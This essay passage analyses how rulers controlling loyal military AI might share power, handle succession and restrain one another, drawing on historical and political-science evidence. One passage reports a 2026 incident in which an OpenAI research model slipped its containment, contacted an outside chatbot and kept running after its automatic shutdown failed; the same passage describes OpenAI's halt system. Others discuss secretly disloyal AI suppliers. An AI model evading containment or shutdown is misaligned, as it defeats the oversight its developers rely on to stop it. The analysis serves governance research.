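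Deadlock can also favour one side. If three of the five members refuse every new order, the machines will either stop or continue with their last instructions. Continuing would benefit a leader whose troops already occupy the capital, so the members need to agree in advance on what the machines will do in a deadlock.

### Limits on command in a democracy

Forethought would apply the same principle to democratic governments. It recommends that no one person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior officials, and judges might be able to veto them.

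The number of systems needed for a coup depends on what the others do. If a tenth of an army's robots could seize the capital while the rest waited for orders, a rule that no officer may command more than a quarter of the robots would be too loose. The limit would have to be below a tenth, or the other robots would need standing instructions to resist.

Forethought also wants governments to develop military AI with systems from several independent companies, which would reduce the risk from secret loyalties. If each company has a 10 percent chance of supplying disloyal systems, an army with one supplier has a 10 percent chance of being entirely disloyal. With four suppliers, that chance falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance that at least one supplier's systems are disloyal rises to 34 percent. The army is safer overall only if the loyal systems would stop the disloyal ones.

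Even if there were several suppliers, a president could order robots that openly obey him from all of them. Limits on command are meant to address that danger, but he might try to abolish them. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It expects some to last because a government cannot change a supplier's contract terms by itself. However, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 suggests that a government may punish a supplier that insists on restrictions. Forethought also argues that many people would seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity. If so, even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some coups.

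### Who can stop the machines

People who share control of an AI system also need to be able to stop it. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

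OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now tries to contain its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system for halting them, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their programs, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

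Rulers who shared such a system would care more about who could order a halt and who could cancel one than about the 35 seconds. At OpenAI, monitoring software is supposed to stop a research job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about how the company handles its models, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject them.

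If halt orders follow the same path, the advisory group has no veto over the leaders. The board might have one, but only if its decisions are final, and its 2023 dismissal of Altman was reversed. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop runaway models and had no particular reason to protect its leaders from one another, so a ruling group that wanted that protection would need different rules.

A power-sharing arrangement could let any one of five members halt the machines but require three to restart them. There would be a 41 percent chance that at least one member was corrupt and could halt them at a bad moment, but the others could restart them within minutes if they agreed. Having models stop when the halt system fails makes sense in a laboratory, but in an army it would let an enemy disarm the state by attacking that system.

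The government could also hold a kill switch. In August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A switch held outside the company could restrain a chief executive who ignored his board. But if the president alone held it, he could shut down every AI company except the one allied with him.

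### People outside the agreement

A binding agreement can endanger anyone it leaves out, including other members of the ruling group. Only the fear of being expelled next keeps the members with power 3, 4 and 5 together, and an unbreakable promise between two of them would remove that fear. The member with 4 would have 57 percent of the power in a pair with 3, but only 44 percent in a pair with 5. The member with 3 would also have a larger share with 4 than with 5. These two would therefore choose each other and expel the strongest member, unless all three had already signed an agreement.

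*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. A member might program his AI to destroy the group's data centres unless he received half the power, and make sure he could not call it off. The others would have good reason to give in. But if two members did this and each demanded 60 percent, nobody could prevent the destruction.

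The public may be in the weakest position. In 1297 Venice's leading families largely restricted membership of the Great Council, which chose the republic's officials, to families that already belonged to it. This protected them from one another and shut out almost everyone else for 500 years. But they admitted newcomers when they needed money, as in the seventeenth century, when they sold noble rank to pay for a long war with the Ottomans over Crete. Rulers with an automated economy might never need to admit newcomers.

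Outsiders have often gained power because rulers quarrelled. The political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued in 1986 that transitions from authoritarian rule begin with divisions inside the regime. A losing faction may seek support outside the regime, as members of the divided committee in *AI 2027* might turn to Congress. If an AI system enforced a settlement of every quarrel, the losers would gain nothing by bringing in the public.

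Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution that already dominated the world and had reliably loyal AI could survive for millions of years. It could assign an AI system to watch each person. They estimate that in 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall below $900. They doubt the institution would have to go this far, since it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it or settling in space beyond its reach.

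*AGI and Lock-in* also describes how the same methods could protect a democracy. An institution could resist every kind of change except those its founders had approved, such as elections or further moral reflection. It could make revolution impossible and still let citizens vote their government out. The founders could also start with an arrangement designed to last a few decades and extend it as they became more certain of what they wanted.

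But a small group that wrote the agreement alone could leave out elections. If its members had also put more than half of their forces under the AI system's control, they could not restore elections later, even unanimously, unless the agreement allowed it. Citizens could demand that courts and an elected parliament hold some of the approval rights, but they would have to make that demand while the rulers still depended on citizens' work.

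## What happens when a ruler or member dies

Even a binding agreement among rulers has to outlast the people who made it. The problem is worse for a person who rules alone. In *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, Rush called a succession crisis the one certain thing in a personal dictatorship, and thought the expectation of it influenced how dictators ruled long before they died.

### Why heirs are dangerous

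A ruler who names an heir gives that person a strong reason to want him dead. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. The economist Gordon Tullock added in *Autocracy* (1987) that the heir can be fairly confident of getting away with killing the ruler, presumably because he would be in charge of any investigation.

A ruler who doesn't name an heir is also in danger. Allies stay loyal partly because they expect the ruler to keep rewarding them, and an old ruler without an heir can't promise them rewards after his death. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain that the allies will then prepare to fight over the succession. One of them may even attempt a coup while the ruler is alive, because the leader of a successful coup becomes the obvious person for the others to support.

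Mao Zedong chose Liu Shaoqi and then Lin Biao as his successor, but turned on both, allegedly because they tried to take over too early (Li, Yu and Zhang 2015, *Successor's Dilemma*). Handing over office while still alive may not prevent conflict with a successor either. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave the presidency of Kazakhstan to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 but kept the chairmanship of the Security Council (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022, *After Putin*). When mass protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev took the chairmanship from him and had the intelligence chief, an ally of Nazarbayev, arrested.

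Most autocrats prefer not to name a successor. In an undergraduate thesis, Lee finds that authoritarian governments had a formal successor only about 21 percent of the time between 1966 and 2023. But in *The Prince—or Better No Prince?*, Kai Konrad and Vai-Lam Mui model an heir who helps protect the ruler from other rivals while also being a threat himself.

The danger also changes over time. *Last step to the throne* (Zhou 2021) models an heir who slowly gains power while trying not to alarm the ruler, who becomes less and less tolerant of him. Near death, the ruler has little reason to start again with a new heir, so conflict in the model is most likely in the middle of their relationship.

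### Replacing members one at a time

A ruling group can fill a dead member's place while the others carry on governing. Suppose seven people share rule and each has a 3 percent chance of dying in any year. The group would need a new member about every five years, whereas a sole ruler's position, with the same risk, would fall vacant about every 33 years. Each vacancy in the group would matter much less, however. The crown-prince problem is also weaker in a group, because someone who murdered one of the seven to get his place would still need the other six to accept him.

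A death can still upset the balance among the survivors. In the group whose members have power 3, 4 and 5, any one death leaves an unequal pair, and the stronger can expel the weaker. Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus dominated Roman politics together from about 60 BC. Crassus died fighting the Parthians in 53 BC, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war, though historians also give other reasons for their quarrel.

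A group of three would therefore need to agree in advance on who inherits a member's soldiers or machines. If one successor takes over all of them, the balance stays at 3, 4 and 5. If the survivors divide them equally, they have 5.5 and 6.5, and the stronger can still expel the weaker.

A ruler's death can also turn one-person rule back into shared rule, as it did when Stalin's lieutenants divided his offices in 1953. *In the Shadows of Great Men* (Jiang, Xi and Xie) argues that the arrangements that ageing leaders make for their succession temporarily limit the next leader's power.

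### European monarchs from 1000 to 1800

Tullock thought that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, could solve both parts of the succession problem. The ruler's allies know whom they will serve next, and the son is young enough to wait for his father to die.

Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs of 42 European states, comparing primogeniture with two other systems. In elective monarchies, the elite chose the next ruler, usually from a royal family. Under agnatic seniority, which was common in Slavic states, the ruler's oldest brother came before his sons. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

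| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, which would make the rule seem more protective than it was. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also compared different periods within the same state, and controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and whether the previous monarch had lost his throne. The risk of deposition was still 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. But only 12 states changed their system, so this result depends on few cases. The researchers also counted a succession law only once it had produced a monarch who lasted a year, which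 leaves out laws that failed immediately.

Monarchs succeeded by a brother were about four times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs succeeded by a son. This fits Tullock's argument, but part of the difference may be because people who overthrow a king also tend to keep his son from the throne.

Elected monarchs had no certain heir, yet they seem to have been safer than monarchs whose brothers were next in line. So a dictator may be less safe with an heir of about his own age than with no heir.

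Successions also endangered everyone else. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (Opalo, 2020) reproduces the summary of a later study of 28 states over 800 years. The study uses only monarchs' natural deaths, since political trouble is unlikely to have determined their timing. It found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, and that wars over the succession became much rarer once hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

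### Modern dictators who died in office

Few modern dictators have a hereditary throne to pass on, but their regimes usually survive their deaths. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examine all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They count a regime as intact if the same group remains in power under the same basic rules.

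| | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup during the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Power typically passes smoothly when a ruler dies in office, as it did in Uzbekistan. Islam Karimov had ruled since independence when he died in September 2016, and his prime minister succeeded him, even though the constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to take over. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain that the allies of a ruler who dies in office have usually chosen to support him until then, and that they would risk their own positions by fighting one another.

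The table exaggerates how much a natural death protects a regime, because many of the other exits were coups and revolts, which happen when a regime is already in trouble. The comparison between kinds of dictatorship is more useful. When the ruler died, 22 percent of highly personalised regimes collapsed, compared with 6 percent of those with a strong party or another institution that could manage the succession. Shared rule seems to survive a death better than one-person rule, but even highly personalised regimes usually find a new leader.

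Written rules may help keep a succession peaceful. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, finds that peaceful transitions in African autocracies are more likely where the constitution designates the vice president as successor. A vice president has money and supporters of his own, which discourages rivals from challenging him. Naming an heir without a power base doesn't work, although a nervous ruler might prefer to do so.

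In Tanzania, where the same party has governed since independence, Vice President Samia Suluhu Hassan took office two days after President John Magufuli died in March 2021. Guinea also had a single ruling party under its first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré. He died in March 1984, and the army seized power about a week later, before the party had chosen a new leader.

Having a vice president may not fully explain why those transitions were peaceful. Sharman examined 103 countries and found that autocracies are less likely to have a vice president when the risk of a coup is high. If rulers appoint one only when they already feel safe, some of those transitions would have been peaceful anyway.

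### How much ageing matters

*AGI and Lock-in* cites two claims that seem to conflict. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, with full results still to come, indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

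Caplan wrote about what governments believed, and Sandberg about how long rulers last. A regime can survive its leader's death and still change direction. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power after Stalin died, but Khrushchev denounced him within three years. The Chinese Communist Party also outlasted Mao, and Deng Xiaoping then opened the economy to markets.

In *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023), Torigian agrees that these successions brought more reform-minded leaders to power. In a Democracy Paradox interview, *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), he says that struggles within China's elite were about handling a suspicious leader whose wishes were hard to guess, rather than about competing policy programmes. If so, a leader's death can change policy greatly even when nobody chose his successor for that purpose.

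The gain could also vary widely between rulers, even if it averages four years. Suppose that 80 out of 100 dictators lose power before age matters, and that the other 20 would each rule for 20 more years if they didn't age. The average gain is four years, but the 20 most durable rulers get all of it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that among personalist leaders since the Cold War who had ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common exit, at 40 percent. Caplan's argument is about what happened after the deaths of Stalin and Mao, who were durable rulers of this kind.

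Sandberg's figure also reflects the other dangers dictators have faced. For example, a ruler might have 30 years left to live and the same chance each year of losing power in some other way.

| Yearly chance of losing power in other ways | Average rule if he ages | Average rule if he doesn't | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 years | 10 years | 0.4 years |
| 5% | 15.7 years | 20 years | 4.3 years |
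| 1% | 26 years | 100 years | 74 years |
| 0.1% | 29.6 years | 1,000 years | 970 years |

If the dangers other than ageing stand at 5 percent, ending ageing adds about as many years as Sandberg estimated. If loyal machines reduced those dangers to 1 percent, it would add 74 years. AI could therefore make ageing the main limit on a ruler's time in power, so the four-year figure is little comfort to anyone worried about AI-enabled control.

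### If rulers stopped ageing

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that medical progress, perhaps sped up by AI, could end human ageing. This is speculative, since no known treatment does so. But some rulers' allies already face a long wait to succeed them. Paul Biya, who has ruled Cameroon since 1982, was 92 when he won an eighth term, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Africa Briefing's *Africa's ageing leaders* warns that intense rivalries tend to break out as such a long reign nears its end, often within the president's family.

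Longer lives could make even a young heir dangerous. Suppose a ruler has 15 years left to live, his son has 50, and a coup by the son would succeed 60 percent of the time and otherwise get him killed. The son can expect 35 years in power if he waits and 30 if he rebels, so he waits. If medicine gave both of them another 200 years, he could still expect 35 years in power by waiting, but 150 by rebelling.

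| Heir | Years in power if he waits | Average years in power if he rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Son with 50 years to live | 35 | 30 |
| Brother with 25 years to live | 10 | 15 |
| Son, with 200 more years for everyone | 35 | 150 |

The extra years don't shorten the son's wait or lengthen the reign that follows, but they make an early coup far more rewarding. In this example, he would choose a coup over waiting if he and his father each gained just over eight years. If neither of them aged, the son might never inherit.

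But the son also has more to lose, because he would lose centuries of comfortable life if a coup failed. If he values a year as heir at more than 60 percent of a year as ruler, longer lives never make rebellion the better choice. A ruler who didn't age would therefore have good reason to treat his heirs and allies generously while they could hurt him, but he could stop once machines had made a coup hopeless.

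In a ruling group, junior members who expected to move up as their elders died would stay junior. They might demand fixed terms or a larger share immediately. The group would also have less need to recruit outsiders. Dictators' deaths have sometimes led to a return to shared rule, and such deaths would become rare.

### Machines that carry out a dead ruler's wishes

Rulers have had little power to enforce their wishes after their deaths. Louis XIV left a will that limited the authority of the Duke of Orléans, who was to be regent for the king's five-year-old heir. Louis died on 1 September 1715, and the next day the Parlement of Paris, a law court, set those limits aside.

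AI executors might be harder to overrule than human ones. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes AI judges for power-sharing agreements, and the same kind of AI could apply a dead ruler's wishes to new situations. Unlike a human regent, it wouldn't age, and an assassin would have to destroy every copy. This is also speculative, because nobody has solved alignment.

A ruler could use an executor to make an heir less dangerous. He might order his machines to obey his daughter after his death, but only if he died naturally. She would then gain nothing by killing him, and his allies would know whom to follow. But she would have a reason to deceive or tamper with the system that judged how he died. If he could also change the order in secret, she could never be sure that she was still his heir, so she would have less reason to wait for him to die naturally.

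The ruler might instead tell the machines to continue his policies after his death and obey nobody. No living person could then block or remove him, and he could no longer change his mind. Allies hoping to succeed him would never get the chance, so they would do best to act before he set up such a system.

### Copies of minds

The most speculative possibility is whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but *AGI and Lock-in* describes it as plausible soon after AGI. A government could then ask a dead ruler's emulation for advice, or let it rule.

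A copy of the ruler that ran while he was alive would be a dangerous heir. It would have his ambition and know his secrets, and it would have no reason to accept a lower rank. The evidence on brothers suggests that rulers should fear heirs of their own age, and a copy would have no age gap. The ruler could keep the copy switched off until he died, but he would then depend on his allies to switch it on, and they might decide not to. Rival factions might also each start a copy, and both copies would have equally good claims to succeed him.

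If the copy did take over, the ruler's death would leave no vacancy for an ally to fill. He could even replace his allies with copies of himself, though copies that had spent years running different ministries might come to disagree.

A group that shared rule could store a copy of every member. If the member with power 3 died, his copy could take command of his forces, so the other two would not be left as an unequal pair who might fight each other. But each member would have to trust that his colleagues could not delete or alter his copy before it was needed.

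## Whether a group would rule better than one person

When a ruler dies, his colleagues care a great deal about which of them takes over, but most other people care more about how the new government will treat them. If a committee of ten would jail people and start wars exactly as a dictator would, the number of rulers would hardly matter to anyone outside the ruling circle.

### War, repression and growth in existing dictatorships

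The political scientist Jessica Weeks studied whether dictators start fewer wars when their colleagues can remove them. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her 2014 book *Dictators at War and Peace*, she compares four kinds of dictatorship. A "machine" is led by a civilian whom other civilians can remove, and a "junta" is led by an officer whom other officers can remove. She calls a leader nobody can remove a "boss" if he is a civilian and a "strongman" if he is a soldier.

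Bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than democracies to start militarised disputes, in which one country threatens, displays or uses force against another. Machines were no more likely than democracies to start them. Bosses and strongmen also lost more of their wars but were more likely to stay in office after a defeat, as Reiter, Downes and colleagues explain in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (2016), a set of reviews of the book. Leaders who can stay in office after losing a war have less reason to avoid risky wars.

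Juntas started more disputes than machines did, even though their leaders were about as likely to lose office after a defeat. Colleagues who could veto a war may support it instead. Argentina's generals removed Galtieri when he lost the Falklands War, but the junta had approved the invasion, and the navy's commander was one of the invasion's keenest supporters.

Colleagues can also push a leader into war. Alexander Downes, one of the reviewers, argues that Weeks overlooks civilian governments that answer to their armies, such as imperial Japan's. Generals in such governments might remove a leader for being too cautious. Another reviewer, Alex Weisiger, suggests that communist ideology might explain some of the results, since several of the machines were communist states.

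Similarly, *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) finds that repression increases as a dictator gains personal power. The paper uses scores that measure degrees of personal power, so the finding doesn't depend on sorting regimes into fixed categories. But such scores count jailing or killing officers without a fair trial as a sign of personal power, so part of the link to repression may come from how personal power is measured.

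Economies also grow more slowly under personalist rule. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compare 176 countries between 1961 and 2010.

| Type of government | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Democracies | 2.4% |
| Autocracies with strong institutions | 2.31% |
| Personalist autocracies | 1.37% |

A difference of one percentage point a year compounds to 64 percent more income after fifty years. The researchers also controlled for lasting differences between countries and for each country's recent growth, because governments often change during a slump. They tried eight ways of identifying autocracies. Where autocracies did worse than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist ones.

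This evidence does not justify oligarchy. Blattman and colleagues count a regime as personalist if one person or a small elite holds power, so a committee of ten might well fall into the category that performed worst. Their examples of institutionalised autocracies are Mexico and Singapore under long-ruling parties, which were much larger than a committee. Even the best dictatorships only matched democracies on growth and on how often they started disputes, and their citizens still couldn't vote them out.

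Some of the differences might also disappear under AI-enabled control. Blattman and colleagues link slower growth under single rulers to low private investment, poor public services and conflict. A ruler who owned an automated economy would not need private investors, and a global regime would have no foreign countries to fight. Repression is more likely to persist, since machines that follow orders would make it easier.

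### What more rulers might add

A group's decisions depend less on any one person's character, and its members can object to one another's plans. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that someone who took over alone might be surrounded by people who depended on him and were afraid to disagree. If he shared power with equals, they could challenge his moral views. Going from one ruler to tens or hundreds would bring most of this benefit.

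To rule better than one person, a group would need members who differ from one another and spend time together. A president and a company's leaders might disagree more than a president and his closest advisers, who may share most of their assumptions. Rulers who each talked only to admirers and flattering AI systems would learn little from one another.

Unlike a sole ruler, rulers with different values can also make deals with each other. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call this moral trade in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose one ruler cares intensely about animals, while another wants a magnificent capital and has no opinion about farming. The first could give up his share of the building budget in return for a ban on factory farms, and both would think the world had improved. A group with no members in power could benefit in the same way if just one ruler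 cared about it.

Similar rulers may have little to trade with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who worship different gods and a third who cares about the environment. Either worshipper could probably make a better deal with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no act of worship would serve both gods.

A ruler in a group can also exploit another ruler's values. One who didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless a ruler who did care gave him what he wanted. If terrible suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel the benefits of trade.

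Some deals benefit everyone involved only if there are many participants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose each ruler values a dollar spent on poverty relief a hundredth as much as a dollar spent on his own projects. If N rulers each contribute a dollar, each gets something worth N/100 dollars to him, so they all gain only if there are more than 100 of them. Ten rulers would gain only from jointly funding causes that each valued more than a tenth as much as his own projects.

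### Whether ten rulers would be enough

In its January 2026 note on world government, Forethought counts each tenfold increase in the number of people represented as an equal gain in moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people takes eight tenfold increases, and going from hundreds of millions to the world's 8 billion adds only about one more. By this measure, replacing one ruler with a group of ten would achieve an eighth of the gain from representing a hundred million people.

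*The value of moral diversity* gives one reason to measure it this way. In its model, a person who has the right values and would devote most of their resources to them could do a great deal of good through moral trade. Nobody knows how common such people are, and estimates range from one in four to one in a million. The figures below treat each tenfold step in that range as equally likely and assume that the rulers differ from one another as much as people picked at random.

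| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one is such a person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% |

Ten rulers would provide about a tenth of the gain from having a million. But Forethought warns that small groups that seize power are likely to have similar backgrounds. If ten conspirators were only as varied as two strangers, the chance would be 4 percent instead of 13 percent, barely higher than with one ruler.

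Adding rulers also raises the chance that one of them wants to destroy everything. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would do so given the chance, so the risk in a group of ten would be at most about 0.1 percent. Across all its models, it suggests that the best number of rulers is between 10,000 and a million, and probably higher once fairness and other considerations are included. These figures depend heavily on guesses, but they suggest that replacing one ruler with ten would achieve much less than preventing rule by a few people altogether.

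### What kind of person takes power

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that people willing to seize power are more likely than average to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, readiness to manipulate others and lack of empathy. He adds that many people with these traits behave badly for personal gain, so a ruler who already had everything might behave better.

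Davidson also thinks that whether people seize power depends more on their respect for law and for other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. Someone might break every rule to take over and then sincerely try to end poverty. AI could also favor manipulative people less, if seizing power came to depend more on understanding the technology than on political intrigue.

An example shows how selection might affect a group. Suppose 2 percent of people are ruthless, and a ruthless person is ten times as likely as anyone else to seize power. About 17 percent of those who seize power would then be ruthless. Suppose three of the people who seize power do so together. They could decide everything by majority vote, or they could fight until one was left. In a fight, a ruthless member would be three times as likely to win as one who isn't.

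| Who rules | Chance that ruthless people are in charge |
|---|---|
| One person picked at random | 2% |
| One person who seized power alone | 17% |
| A majority of three people who seized power together | 8% |
| The winner of a fight among the three | 28% |

A sole ruler who has defeated his allies has gone through selection twice, first in seizing power and then in beating them. This is a good reason to prefer a group that stays together, but the figures for the three assume that they chose one another without regard to character. If each leader, ruthless or not, recruited only people like himself, the last two figures would both be 17 percent.

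Conspirators have reason to avoid partners who might betray them, so they might choose people who keep promises to friends. Such people could still treat everyone else terribly. Members of a group that forms lawfully, such as the committee in *AI 2027*, instead gain their positions through elections, appointments or promotions, which can also reward ambition but do not require anyone to break the law.

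### How groups can rule badly

Rulers can make deals with each other that harm other people. When Octavian, Antony and Lepidus took charge of Rome in 43 BC, they drew up a joint list of people to kill. Ancient historians report that each man gave up someone he might have protected. Octavian let Antony add the orator Cicero to the list, Antony gave up his uncle, and Lepidus gave up his brother. The uncle and the brother survived, but Antony's soldiers killed Cicero. Trade is attractive because each party gets something it wants, as all three rulers did here, but their victims had no part in the bargain.

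The three later fought one another, and ordinary Romans suffered in those wars too. A sole ruler with no rivals has nobody to fight for control of the state. Small groups also have good reason to give themselves private benefits, as selectorate theory predicts, although a sole ruler can keep everything for himself.

A group can also protect an abuse that benefits all its members. An autocrat can act more quickly than such a group, both to end an abuse and to start one. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861 over the objections of many nobles who owned them. A council of landowners, each with a veto, would very probably have refused. Alexander still had to consider the nobles' interests, and the peasants had to pay for their land in instalments scheduled over 49 years.

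Majority voting would remove the single veto, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a majority could then ban things it cared little about, even if they mattered enormously to a minority. The rulers who lost the vote might have been willing to give up a lot to prevent the ban, but voting gives them no way to make that trade.

### A debate about rulers with obedient AI

In 2026 two writers on LessWrong debated how risky it would be for powerful AI to obey one or a few people. One of them, cousin_it, expects such rulers to treat everyone else badly. He argues that people have usually suffered more when their rulers were more powerful and less accountable. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians fairly well, while his regime in the Congo was horrific. cousin_it thinks the difference in power mattered more than the king's character.

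He does not expect AI advisers to restrain such a ruler, because rulers like advisers who agree with them and would choose AI that agreed with them too. A well-meaning ruler could still force his religion or ideology on everyone. Competition between several rulers might be even worse, because those who spent the least on ordinary people would have the most left to fight their rivals.

The strongest objection to this argument is that Leopold's men terrorised the Congolese to make them collect rubber, but a ruler with robots would not need forced labour. cousin_it answers that people whose labour is not needed can also be in danger. The United States drove Native Americans from their land even though it did not need their labour. But settlers wanted that land, and a ruler with access to the resources of space might have little use for other people's land.

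The other writer, Seth Herd, is cautiously hopeful. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he writes that most people, including most powerful people, care at least a little about others. He thinks rulers become cruel mainly through the struggle for power, because they fear that losing would mean death or torture. A ruler whom nobody could threaten wouldn't have that fear, and he might become a better person over decades or centuries.

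Herd also blames much of the suffering under dictators on bad information. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. The chief did so by slaughtering so many animals that production later collapsed. An honest superintelligent adviser could have warned Khrushchev that the promise was impossible. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one secure ruler at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 percent. He does not call these odds safe, and says he would prefer a slower approach to building such AI.

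A commenter on Herd's essay replied that people who hurt others only for gain, as Herd described, are still doing ordinary evil, and that a ruler might enjoy humiliating people even if he made no money from it. Herd answered that most people have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter to such a ruler. But he is predicting how people would behave in a position that nobody has ever held, so history can't confirm his optimism.

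The way rich people behave today gives some reason for doubt. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires, with about $16 trillion between them, could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes. They give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that. Evidently, having far more money than they need doesn't make most people very generous. However, 6 percent of a vastly larger economy might still make everyone else comfortable, if the ruler spent it on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that more time to think would lead people to the same values, because people start with different values and may not want to act on conclusions they find strange.

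Herd thinks a small, cooperative group in control of one superintelligent system would probably be safer than a single ruler. If the system gave weight to every member's wishes, one sadist would have less influence. But this works only if no member could gain by starting a power struggle. Herd fears rivals who each have their own AI, because competition would make them more ruthless and might lead one to strike first. cousin_it also thinks competition would make rulers worse, but would rather many people had AI than only a few.

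Shared rule is hard to design because separate forces give the rulers some protection against expulsion but also the means to fight a war. The public might therefore be safer if the rulers shared a single system, even though each ruler might feel safer with his own.

### Whether sharing power makes a bad regime last longer

Making a dictator share power may help his regime survive during his lifetime as well as when he dies. Blattman and colleagues discuss why personalist rulers may be less secure even while they are alive. Without a working party or legislature, these rulers find it harder to win over rivals before a conflict starts, and they face the commitment problem in Myerson's model. A power-sharing agreement could solve both problems.

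Suppose a dictator has a 5 percent chance of losing power each year and a ruling group has a 2 percent chance. The dictator's regime would last 20 years on average and the group's would last 50. Replacing the dictator with the group would reduce the total harm only if the group did less than 40 percent as much harm each year as the dictator.

However, a personalist regime isn't always easier for its own citizens to remove. Chin, Song and Wright argue in *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* that loyal security forces help explain why many dictatorships rarely face mass protests and why uprisings often fail when those forces attack them. Research by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, summarised in Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, finds that when personalist regimes do end, they tend to give way to new dictatorships, as in the Democratic Republic of Congo after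 Mobutu, or to failed states, as in Somalia after Siad Barre.

Dan Reiter suggests that the United States can have peace without turning every dictatorship into a democracy, because Weeks's results imply that a civilian dictator who answers to other elites can be as peaceful as a democracy. A foreign government that followed this advice might support a ruling party against its leader, which could prevent a war but also help the party stay in power.

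AI could change the trade-off. If a sole ruler had reliably loyal machines and did not age, his regime might last as long as any group's. There would then be little point in letting him rule alone in the hope that he would soon fall. Making him share power is most likely to help a bad regime survive before that point, while he still needs people who could abandon him.

Who gets a share of control also matters. If a leader has to share approval rights over military AI only with his allies, they might restrain him, but they would also have strong reason to help him keep everyone else out of power. Independent judges and opposition legislators could also restrain him and would have much less reason to keep the regime in power, but a country would probably have to give them approval rights while it was still a democracy.
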